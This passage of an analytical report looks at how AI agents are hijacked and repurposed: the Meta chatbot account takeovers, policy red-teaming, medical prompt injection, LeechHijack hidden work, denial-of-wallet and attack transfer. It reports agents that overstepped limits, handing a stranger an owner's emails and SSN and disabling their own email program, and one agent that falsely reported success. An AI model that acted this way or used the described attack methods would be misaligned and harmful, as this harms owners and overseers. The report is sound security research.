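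The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the method. The attacker made his connection appear to come from the account owner's region, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link a new email address that he controlled. The assistant sent a confirmation code there, then a link to reset the password. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'*, TechCrunch verified that a mailbox an attacker controlled received such a code. Researchers disagreed about whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, would have stopped the attack.

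Meta said that more than 20,000 Instagram accounts were hacked and stolen (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). They included a dormant Obama White House account and the account of the cosmetics chain Sephora. Some attackers wanted short usernames, which can sell for six figures, and two of the stolen names were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. Most of the accounts were presumably worth far less, but an attempt could take little more than a short chat.

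The Decoder calls this both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. The second term fits better, because the attackers asked the model for a service it was meant to provide, and nothing behind it checked that they owned the account. They don't seem to have talked the model out of any rule. A model that was better at resisting manipulation would have had little basis for telling the attackers from the real owners, who could have typed the same request.

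The Decoder suggests that Meta should have required confirmation through the old email address or a previously verified device. That would have stopped these attacks, but it would also have shut out owners who had lost access to both, who are among those who most need account recovery. Meta would still have needed a slower process for them, with more proof of identity.

Account owners bore most of the harm. Some couldn't reach a human through the usual channels, and Meta's manual review reportedly took days, while attackers could resell a username within minutes. Meta disabled the assistant's access to email changes and password resets on the evening of May 29, the day the wave of prominent takeovers began. But Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

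### Agents that have to follow a policy

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) measured how often a model breaks a rule it has been given, which the Instagram case doesn't show. It tested simulated support agents for an airline and a shop, using an existing set of customer-service tasks adapted so that each customer wanted something the policy prohibited. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

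A second group of models played the customer. One picked out the parts of the policy that blocked the customer's request, others planned what to say and what to leave out, and the last held the conversation. For example, a customer with a ticket he couldn't cancel might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that he had the cheapest fare. If the agent refused, he could repeat the false claim later.

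The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the customer. The researchers ran each of the 20 airline cases and 30 shop cases four times.

| Agent's model | Airline, per attempt | Airline, at least once in four | Shop, per attempt | Shop, at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
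| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The GPT-4o airline agent still took the forbidden action in 42.5% of attempts when the customer simply asked for it, without any plan. Some of these failures therefore look more like mistakes in applying a complicated policy than successful manipulation.

The shop agents did much better. They had to verify the customer's identity with a tool before doing anything sensitive. An agent can follow that rule without judging whether a story is true, which may explain the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Nakash and colleagues stress that agents sometimes broke even this simple rule. A shop could remove the remaining risk by blocking its other tools until the verification tool has succeeded.

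The researchers also tried to strengthen the rules without changing the tools. They told the agents that the policy outranked the customer, repeated the whole policy before every reply, or repeated only the relevant parts. Repeating only the relevant parts worked best, but with four attempts the planned attacks still succeeded in more than 80% of cases, averaged over the five models.

These rates are probably too high for a present-day agent. The models date from 2024, and the attacker could read the entire policy, which a real customer often can't. The cases were also few and synthetic. But the simulated attacker didn't learn from one attempt to the next, as a real one would. The airline results are better evidence that wording alone is a weak control than of how often airlines lose money. An airline's booking system normally records the fare and any insurance, so the tool that cancels tickets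 could check both without asking the customer.

### Agents of Chaos

Nakash and colleagues' agents each had one customer and a written policy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with far more freedom. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a small group of live agents, and the paper describes eleven case studies.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could also use email, store files and run commands on their machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

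Several agents listed and transferred files, ran commands and used internet services when people who didn't own them asked. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine unrelated emails.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had put invented personal details. It refused to give a stranger the owner's Social Security number. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details. A mail tool that gave access only to the owner would have blocked both requests.

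Some requests wasted resources or caused damage. Two agents kept a conversation going for about an hour because a stranger had told each to reply to the other. An agent named Ash disabled its own email program after someone asked it to delete a secret. It then reported success, although the email was still on the provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. Each failure they document proves that such a failure is possible, so p in the profit formula is above zero in this setting. The study can't establish how large p is, how many attempts a typical attacker would need, whether Claude or Kimi is safer, or how much a particular safeguard would help.

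The researchers deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They also removed the limits on which tools the agents could use. An owner who follows the advice faces a smaller risk than the study might suggest. A company can't follow it with a support agent, because its customers are strangers, but it can deny the agent command-line access and limit it to one customer's records at a time.

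### Changed medical advice

A healthcare agent can cause harm by giving a patient bad advice, revealing somebody's records or taking an action such as wrongly renewing a prescription. Evidence of one failure isn't evidence of the others, because a chatbot with no tools can give dangerous advice but can't prescribe anything.

The most dramatic figures come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The study ran 216 simulated conversations about 12 medical problems, half with injected text and half as controls. The injected text pushed the model towards a particular remedy, sometimes citing invented research. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the models still gave the bad advice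 two turns later.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed every time, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 83.3% of conversations. These were small, cheap models. The researchers then used a refined attack to try to make three leading models of October 2025 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It worked in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

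The headline rate combines successes that differ widely in how dangerous they are. Red ginseng, a herbal remedy, accounts for 45 of the 102 successes. The team's clinicians rated some of those cases as only moderately harmful, but others involved cancer or bleeding.

The attacker in this study tampers with the patient's messages on their way to the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that much control could often rewrite the answer on the patient's screen too, however well the model resisted. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* assumes an attacker with even more access, who can add text to the model's own instructions. Neither study covers a stranger who opens a medical chatbot and asks for something. Any bad advice he gets reaches only him unless the chatbot stores it or passes it on.

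### Patient records

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) studied whether medical agents open identifying details they don't need. The researchers gave five models clinical questions about 100 synthetic patients and ran 374,000 trials in total. The questions relevant here could be answered from medical information alone, but the agent also had a tool that returned identifying details. Those details contained unique marker text, so the researchers could tell whether they appeared in the answer.

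The researchers varied how strictly the written instructions limited access and how the user phrased the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the details unnecessarily in 13.8 to 96.9% of trials under the weakest instructions and in 1.3 to 6.7% under the strictest. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the weakest instructions and in none under the two strictest levels.

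A false claim of permission was the most effective request. When the user said somebody had already approved the access, the same three models opened the details in 43 to 76% of trials at the three stricter levels, compared with 0.3 to 1.3% when he just asked the question. The agents could not check the claim.

Stricter wording also interfered with necessary access. At the second-strictest level, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to open identifying details in 15.4% of the cases where the task required them.

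The researchers then added a check between the agent's request and the tool and tested it on requests that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest instructions.

| What decided whether the tool would run | Unnecessary requests let through, of 1,356 | Necessary requests blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, checking its own requests | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
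| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule is perfect by design because it uses the researchers' own list of which tasks need the details. The two models also received the researchers' criterion for what counts as necessary, so a hospital that had to work out the criterion itself would do worse. But a hospital that knows what type of task an agent is doing doesn't need a model to decide which records to open.

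These results show a privacy problem within the hospital rather than theft, since the simulated user never received another patient's file. Under the strictest instructions, 48 to 93% of the unnecessary lookups left no trace in the agent's answer, so a hospital can't find such lookups by reading what its agent writes and has to log what the agent opens.

There is no evidence of outsiders getting patient records from a deployed agent. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical example in which someone asks a poorly secured system to list every patient with HIV.

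### Prescriptions in Utah

The closest thing to a test of a deployed medical service involves Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah under a state pilot that began around the start of 2026. That January, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that false regulatory updates got the chatbot to triple the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin and to classify methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard said the flaws were still there in March, although Doctronic's support system had twice marked Mindgard's report as resolved.

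Mindgard didn't test the system that handles refills in Utah. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah system can only renew medicines a patient already takes, from a list of 190, and can't change a dose. It checks earlier prescriptions against a database, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin. "I can convince a chatbot to say that red is green," he said, but that doesn't issue a prescription.

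If the system works as Pavelle describes, he is right about the OxyContin example, because Mindgard changed what the model wrote and the limits are in software the model can't rewrite. No independent test has confirmed his description, and Mindgard said it couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

Text can still lead to an action if a person relies on it. SC Media reports that Mindgard got the altered dose into a clinical note, which the service could pass to a doctor for approval. Doctronic says a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah, so in those places the doctor would have to catch the error. A tripled OxyContin dose would stand out, but a doctor might miss a smaller change to a less notorious drug.

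ABC News's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors in Utah were still reviewing all refill orders, but that the company expected to end these reviews soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah in March to halt the programme. They were worried about side effects and drug interactions, which can harm even a patient who answers every question honestly. Patients can also lie when the chatbot asks about their medical history, and a database can't always reveal this, which is a problem for human doctors too.

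The list of medicines also reduces what an attacker could gain. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions concern that people with addictions might manipulate the system, but the pilot excludes commonly abused drugs. Pavelle doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol.

Researchers have got a public medical chatbot to give dangerous advice, but none of these reports documents an unauthorised prescription or an injured patient. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the Utah service is new and doctors were checking its work.

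### Two successes on the same formula

The earlier profit formula applies to both a free coding answer and a changed patient record. The attacker's figures for the coding answer come from the earlier example of an adapter for the garden shop's chat.

Suppose a clinic's agent can edit patients' medication lists. An attacker gets it to add a drug to a stranger's list, collects a refill in that person's name and resells it for $50. Each attempt takes 20 messages, and one in 100 succeeds. One false entry in ten leads a doctor to give the patient the wrong treatment, resulting in $20,000 in hospital costs. All these figures are invented.

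| | Free coding answer | Changed patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per attempt (c) | 0.1 cents | 2 cents |
| Success rate (p) | 90% | 1% |
| Value of a success to the attacker (v) | 1 cent | $50 |
| Attacker's average profit per attempt, before F | 0.8 cents | 48 cents |
| Average loss to others per attempt | 0.5 cents | about $20 |

Both attacks cost the attacker next to nothing per attempt, but the second does about 4,000 times as much harm. Very little of that harm would appear on the clinic's bill for the model, which would rise by about ten cents per attempt. An operator who watches only for unusual spending would therefore miss the person changing records, even though they would catch the freeloader.

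A rule in the agent's instructions lowers p, but how much depends on the model and on how the attacker words the request. If the editing tool accepts changes only from a logged-in clinician, p falls to zero for anyone who has access only to the chat. Excluding drugs that people can resell lowers v for a thief, but not for someone who wants to hurt a particular patient.

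## Third-party tools that give an agent hidden work

The author of a tool can slip extra work into its reply to an agent and collect the answer from the agent's next call.

Suppose the owner of the firm behind the garden shop's parcel tracker wants exam questions answered for free.

1. A customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent calls the tracker.
2. The tracker replies with an exam question, as if it were part of the lookup.
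3. The model works out the answer and includes it in its next request to the tracker.
4. The owner gets his answer, and the tracker returns the parcel's location.
5. The agent tells the customer where her parcel is.

The shop pays for the extra tokens, but a permission check does not catch the attack, because the shop allows the agent to call the tracker and the tracker to reply. Catching it would require checking whether the exam question is relevant to the parcel.

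### The LeechHijack experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in December 2025 and called it LeechHijack. They gave agents ordinary tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step problems that need web searches, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hidden work was multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They tested four models and three kinds of deployment: everything on the user's machine, everything in the cloud, and a hybrid in which the tools run on remote servers.

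The paper's headline success rate of 77.25% is an average for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, across the three kinds of deployment, though the paper's summary seems to apply it to all four models. The rate is the share of exam questions the agent answered correctly, so an agent that did the work but got it wrong counts as a failure. The table shows the results for all four models when the user's own tasks came from GAIA.

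| Model | Developer's published MMLU score | Correct answers as hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.4% | 43.6% |

Guessing would get about 25%, so the answers from Gemini were not worth much. A tool's author can't choose which model his victims use.

All four models are now old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3.1, in August 2025. Leading models have since become much better at resisting planted instructions, but this has mostly been tested with harmful tasks. A model has less reason to refuse a harmless exam question, so the improvement may not carry over.

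On average, an extra task used 18.62% as many tokens as a normal request. The averages for individual models ranged from about 8% to 29%, depending on the user's task. But the victim's total token use didn't rise by the same amount, because the agents often took a different path through the user's task after the interruption. The change in total use ranged from a 10% fall to a 51% rise.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack was followed by a drop in how often one hybrid agent, Pydantic-AI, succeeded at the user's tasks. Its success rate fell in six of seven groups of tests, by 7 to 25 percentage points, which some users would notice. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the attack leaves the agent's own work intact.

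They also had a second model check the agents' logs for such an attack. It caught 96% of attacks on one agent but only 39% on another, whose logs were more complicated.

### What a stolen answer is worth

Zhang and colleagues say an attacker could make money from the attack, but they didn't measure what the answers would sell for. One way to test the claim is to compare what the victim pays for an answer with what the attacker would have paid for it.

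An extra task generally used more than 6,000 tokens, largely because the model had to re-read the conversation so far. Suppose the exam question is 150 tokens long and the model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, which is typical of a small commercial model. A more expensive model with the same price ratio would raise both costs by the same factor.

| | Answer with 200 tokens of working | Answer of a single letter |
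|---|---|---|
| Victim's cost for the extra task | 0.68 cents | 0.60 cents |
| Attacker's cost to ask the model himself | 0.12 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Victim's loss per dollar the attacker saves | about $6 | about $34 |
| The same, if re-read text costs a tenth as much | about $1.50 | about $4 |

The last row matters because some providers give a large discount on text the model has already processed. The discount reduces the victim's loss, but it doesn't help the attacker, who saves about a tenth of a cent per question at most.

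The attacker also gets worse answers than he could buy. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the same question to several victims and comparing their answers. If each victim is right 77.25% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three will be right about 87% of the time. That only matches DeepSeek's published score, and the three victims together lose about $18 for each dollar he saves. The errors probably aren't independent, since copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong.

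When the hidden tasks are exam questions, LeechHijack earns the attacker very little and costs the victims far more. Suppose 1,000 shops install the tracker and each shop's agent does ten extra tasks a day. With three victims per question, the tracker's author gets about 3,300 answers a day. They save him less than $4 a day, so he would need more than four months to recover $500 worth of work on the tool. If he sold the answers at the discounts that silver.inc advertised, he would take in about $2 a day. The shops would lose $68 a day before any discount.

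### Work that would pay better

The victim loses so much more than the attacker saves because the model reads thousands of tokens to write a couple of hundred. The two amounts are nearly equal when a short request produces a long answer. At the same prices, a 10,000-token article would cost the attacker 5.0 cents to buy and the victim about 5.6 cents to produce. The attacker would save more than 40 times as much per task as with an exam question.

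A long document is less suitable. Summarising 50,000 tokens would cost the victim about 5.8 cents, only slightly more than the attacker would pay. But the document stays in the conversation, so if the agent makes five more calls to finish its owner's job, it re-reads the document each time, which adds 25 cents at full price.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test long answers, and they expect the attack to succeed less often on complicated work. They suggest that attackers could use the attack to gather information or fill in templates. Small, cheap models do those jobs well, so attackers could buy the same work elsewhere at a low price.

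As with other stolen access, the hidden work can be worth more than the provider's list price to someone the provider has banned, or to an attacker when the work uses the agent's own accounts or records.

MCP has an optional feature called sampling, which lets a tool server send the user's software a prompt and get back the model's answer. This would suit a thief better than LeechHijack because the server writes the prompt, so the model needn't reread the whole conversation. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks and defences for MCP, lists misuse of sampling as a way to get free output at the user's expense.

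Unit 42 tested this on a widely used coding assistant, using a server whose code-summary tool also secretly requested a story. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words on the user's credits. The server received them, but the user saw only the summary. At the prices above, 1,000 words cost roughly two-thirds of a cent whether the attacker or the victim pays, so the victim loses about a dollar for each dollar the attacker saves.

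Unit 42 tested only one product, and others may show users the full output. MCP also lets the user's software review or change the server's request before the model runs. The test did not cover how an attacker would get a malicious server installed, which is probably the hardest part of the attack.

### Making a tool and getting it installed

A malicious tool costs almost nothing to write. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had models write tools that steal files, delete data or do other damage. A separate program checked that each tool worked and differed enough from earlier ones, and sent failures back for another try. The average cost of a working tool was $0.013 with GPT-4o, $0.016 with Gemini 3 Pro, $0.017 with GPT-5.2 and $0.033 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even at the highest price, 1,300 tools would cost about $43.

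None of the 13 kinds of damage in the study involves giving the model hidden work. The "resource hijacking" that Hu and colleagues describe uses up the victim's processors but doesn't affect the token bill. A tool like LeechHijack also needs a server to hand out questions and collect answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of building one.

Hu and colleagues point out that an attack also requires users to install the tool and the agent to choose it, and their figures cover neither. Getting the agent to choose the tool seems to be the easier of the two. In *A2M*, an agent running on GLM-4.6 called the malicious tools 93.6% of the time, averaged over four kinds of attack. *Les Dissonances* tested 66 real tools from two popular collections and found that, for at least 75% of them, a malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's work by claiming to do a useful step before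 or after the real tool runs. But in both studies, the malicious tool was already available to the agent.

Publishing a tool is easy too. *Les Dissonances* notes that some platforms let anyone upload a tool without review, and others list projects from GitHub. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 add-ons for OpenClaw agents, found 49 that were probably malicious. But a malicious add-on earns nothing unless someone installs it, and a new tool has a lot of competition. Hu and colleagues counted more than 20,000 tools in one directory and more than 934,000 in another.

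The operators of SmartLoader, a malware campaign, put far more effort into getting their tools installed. According to the security company Straiker, they spent months building credibility with fake GitHub accounts that posed as contributors to their projects. They then got their doctored tool servers into public MCP directories, and one was still listed when The Hacker News (2026) reported on the campaign in February. Those months count toward F in the profit formula, and the three cents for writing a tool is negligible by comparison.

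SmartLoader's tool servers installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A tool that runs on the user's own computer can often read the files where an agent's keys are stored, and the thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 worth of inference in three weeks. An attacker with that kind of access has much more to gain from theft than from hidden work worth a tenth of a cent per question.

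Hidden work makes more sense for a tool that runs on its author's own server, since such a tool can't read the user's files. It would also suit someone who has already done the work of getting a tool widely installed. Zhang and colleagues warn that an author could run a legitimate tool until many people depend on it, then start sending extra tasks. At a million tasks a day, even a tenth of a cent each comes to about $1,000 a day, but the author would be risking a successful product.

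### Running up the bill

Some attacks waste an agent's tokens without producing anything the attacker can use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this "denial of wallet". The attacker gets the agent to repeat itself, call expensive services or write huge outputs until its owner's budget runs out.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version in which the attacker is a paying customer. He subscribes to business software that includes an agent, and the provider pays for the agent's model use. He supplies a tool that truthfully reports whether a background job, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. He then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to check that the job is complete before stopping. If new updates keep arriving, the job never finishes and the agent keeps checking.

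In one test, the agent had to create a chat channel and post a message. With Qwen3.8-27B, this normally took five tool calls. Under attack, the agent made 200, the limit the researchers had set, but still completed the task. In a similar test with a limit of 40 calls, the agent made only five when no updates were pending. When the researchers left out the request to check the job, it didn't use the attacker's tool at all.

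The largest increase in the study, 93.88 times, came from Claude Sonnet 5 on a benchmark of simulated apps, where requests rose from 29 to about 2,700. The agent was limited to 60 steps, so most of those requests must have come from programs it wrote, which would load the provider's servers without using many tokens. On five sets of business tasks, tool calls increased about tenfold on average across the four models and fourfold for Sonnet 5. Yu and colleagues chose the tasks, simulated the endless updates, and reported the worst run for some tasks, so a typical provider should expect a smaller increase.

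Yu and colleagues also estimated the effect on token use in a smaller comparison of 12 attacked runs. The median run used 8.70 times as many tokens as normal, but only 1.62 times as many if the model didn't have to process repeated text again. If the task normally costs the provider ten cents, the attack adds 77 cents by the first measure and about six cents by the second. The actual bill, which they didn't measure, would probably fall in between, depending on the provider's discount for repeated text.

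The malicious tools in *A2M* did more damage in that paper's tests, raising token costs to 32.4 times the normal level. When Yu and colleagues adapted one of the paper's published tool replies for their own comparison, token use rose by only about a fifth. They hadn't tuned the reply to their tasks and models, so this wasn't a fair replication, but it suggests that such attacks need new work for each target.

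The *OverServe* attacker gets no extra useful work. He gets the channel he asked for, which he would have got anyway, and a long series of status reports he has no use for. He also pays for a subscription, so the provider knows which account to close. In the profit formula, v is zero unless he benefits from the provider's loss, as a competitor or blackmailer might. Yu and colleagues don't report any real case.

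A thief wants the victim's bill to stay low enough that the owner keeps using the tool, while an attacker trying to cause expense wants it as high as possible. A cap on calls or spending per task would therefore prevent most of the damage in *OverServe*, but do little against a thief's extra task that uses less than a fifth as many tokens as a normal request.

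## How the threat model changes

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Defenders usually assume that attackers have only their own money, skill, accounts and tools. A lone fraudster can't afford a million model calls, a banned customer can't log in, and someone who can't write an exploit has to buy one. Defenders rely on these limits when they decide which attacks to ignore. But an attacker who repurposes agents can use other people's money, accounts and tools.

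Security teams have had to drop part of this assumption before. In "living off the land" attacks, an intruder uses software already on the victim's machine, such as Windows PowerShell, so he doesn't have to bring malware that a scanner might recognise. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that people run on their own computers. In the paper's demonstration, the attacker already controls a user's account. His script describes the functions it needs but contains no malicious code. It finds a model on the machine, has the model write the functions, and runs them to delete files from a training dataset.

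This was a proof of concept with one small model, so it doesn't establish how often such an attack would work. The intruder also has to use whatever model he finds, a limit he wouldn't face with PowerShell. Some models refuse harmful requests, and wording that gets past one model's refusals may fail on another. Someone who repurposes the garden shop's agent has the same problem.

Four stronger claims about repurposing are that the attacker's budget no longer limits the scale of an attack, that bans and identity checks affect the operator rather than the attacker, that one method works on many agents, and that redirected agents pass the attacker's instructions to other agents.

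### The attacker's budget

An attacker with free inference can run attacks that succeed too rarely to cover the cost of paid inference. The thief who took METR's key used about $600,000 worth of inference, more than most criminals would buy. The attack agent that Symantec caught was supposed to run for up to 100,000 steps on someone else's model.

An attack that spreads by itself can shift even more of the cost to the agents' owners. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one in *AgentWorm*, where each infected agent tries to persuade the next in up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each. In real use, the owners would pay for all of these conversations, while the attacker would pay for the first message.

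An attacker who wants a cheap, capable model can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the files, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. No provider can ban someone who runs their own model, and Oesch and colleagues note that versions without safety training are available. Stealing inference therefore mostly saves an attacker the cost of computing.

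Attackers can develop planted text with little computing time. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had one model write planted text, test it on a target agent and improve it. A run took about 0.6 hours for text aimed at a single task and 2.4 hours for text meant to work on many tasks, so the computing time needed would stop few attackers.

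A better model can still make a large difference. Hofer and colleagues compared planted text written by GPT-5 with planted text written by the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Planted text | Target | Success with GPT-5-mini as writer | Success with GPT-5 as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one task | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| For many tasks | Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| For one task | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
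| For many tasks | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The model that writes better helped most with text for many tasks, which is also what an attacker needs for a large campaign. The two models differ in size rather than age, so the results don't show how much a four-month lead would help. They suggest that stolen access to a frontier model could be valuable to someone who can't buy access because the provider has banned them or restricts the model.

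The objection is right for most attacks, then, but how much inference an attacker can use still depends less on his own money than on the victim's limits and how long the theft goes unnoticed. In the CrowdStrike case, the cloud provider's rate limits cut the traffic to very little after two minutes, while the thief in the METR case continued for three weeks. If the garden shop caps its model spending at $50 a day and checks the bill once a month, an attacker can use up to about $1,500 worth of inference before anyone looks. Even with free inference, he may still need money mules to collect his gains, or months of work to get a malicious tool installed.

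### Bans and identity checks

Model providers check accounts, but an attacker using the shop's key or chat appears under the shop's account. If the provider detects the abuse and closes the account, the shop loses its support agent and the attacker looks for another agent to use. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker seems to have filled in the provider's screening form in the victim's name.

Resale puts another party between the provider and the person using the model. Hou and colleagues describe relays that hold the logins for an AI product and manage their customers' accounts, limits and charges themselves. The provider sees the relay's account but has no direct way to identify its customers. On 298 of the 1,588 inference paths, the code imports or stores login credentials, so a relay can keep using an account without anyone signing in again.

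The objection is that an operator is much easier to deal with than an anonymous attacker. The operator is identifiable, has a contract with the provider and usually has some staff, so the provider can tell it to fix the fault or lose access. The repair keeps out everyone who was using that fault, including attackers who could get around a ban by opening a new account.

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) attacked 12 widely used agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and found that all 12 were vulnerable. Their attacks got text from a web page or tool into a file that the agent reloads later, sometimes as a more trusted kind of instruction, so the text could outlast the session in which the agent first read it. After the researchers reported the flaws, some developers, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, released new versions to reduce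 the threat.

Those developers have engineers who can respond to a report, but many people who run agents don't. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 OpenClaw configurations published on GitHub, 36 of them backups and 14 from active deployments. Thirty-one required a login to call the agent, but none restricted which commands the agent could run or used OpenClaw's sandbox, which confines the agent's actions to a temporary container. The sandbox would have stopped the attack in the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that these figures show poor adoption of the controls but don't prove that every live agent was exploitable. People who publish their configurations may also be less careful than others.

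A provider has no leverage over an operator who hosts the model himself. The owner of an open Ollama server has no provider account to lose, and someone would have to find him before asking him to close the server. Even a large operator can be slow to act. People had reportedly discussed the weakness in Meta's assistant for about two months before Meta acted. Until the operator acts, banning the attacker achieves little, because he isn't using an account of his own.

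### One method, many agents

If thousands of companies build their agents on a few models, an attacker may be able to develop one attack and use it on all of those agents. This would spread F, the one-time cost in the earlier profit formula, over many more attempts.

Two public contests run by Gray Swan found that attacks often work on more than one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier contest, held in spring 2025, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. One attack template, in which the attacker only had to change the goal, worked in 45 to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models. It also worked in 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3, from two other developers.

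Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, after a later contest with 13 models. They replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model they could, keeping the scenario the same.

| Model that the attack first beat | Model it was replayed on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
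| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models | Other weak models | 25–64% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

An attack that beats a resistant model is therefore far more useful to an attacker than one that beats a weak model. Practising on a free open-weight model wouldn't have helped much against Claude. But only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt ideas that had worked on one model to others, which may have inflated the results. Participants also saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound.

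Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks rarely transferred from a weak model to other developers' strong ones. Attacks tuned on the small Qwen3-4B worked 22 to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. However, these attacks consisted of a command surrounded by near-gibberish tuned to one model. Contest participants mostly used readable arguments and false instructions, which depend less on a particular model's details.

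Two companies that use the same model give it different instructions and tools. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested part of this difference by changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They took attacks that had worked on a simple agent, one that does everything through a command line, and replayed them on Claude Code and Codex with the same model, task and planted text. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) still worked, with rates from 9.3% to 35.7% depending on the model and harness.

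The 78% failure rate probably exaggerates how much a different harness protects an agent. Nguyen and colleagues counted an attack as working after a single successful run, and some of those attacks would have failed if repeated on the original agent. In Dziemian and colleagues' replays, attacks often failed on the same model they had first beaten. If half of the 456 attacks were repeatable, changing the harness stopped about 55% of those, not 78%. More than half of the replays in new harnesses used GPT-4o-mini, which completed only 14 to 21% of its ordinary tasks there, compared with 63% in the main experiment. It may often have failed before it could carry out the attacker's instructions.

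Attackers can also adapt a method to a different product. Zhang and colleagues built a self-spreading attack for OpenClaw, but a direct copy failed on Hermes Agent, a separate product. Hermes loads add-ons differently, and its scanner blocked the original versions every time. After the researchers redesigned the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw.

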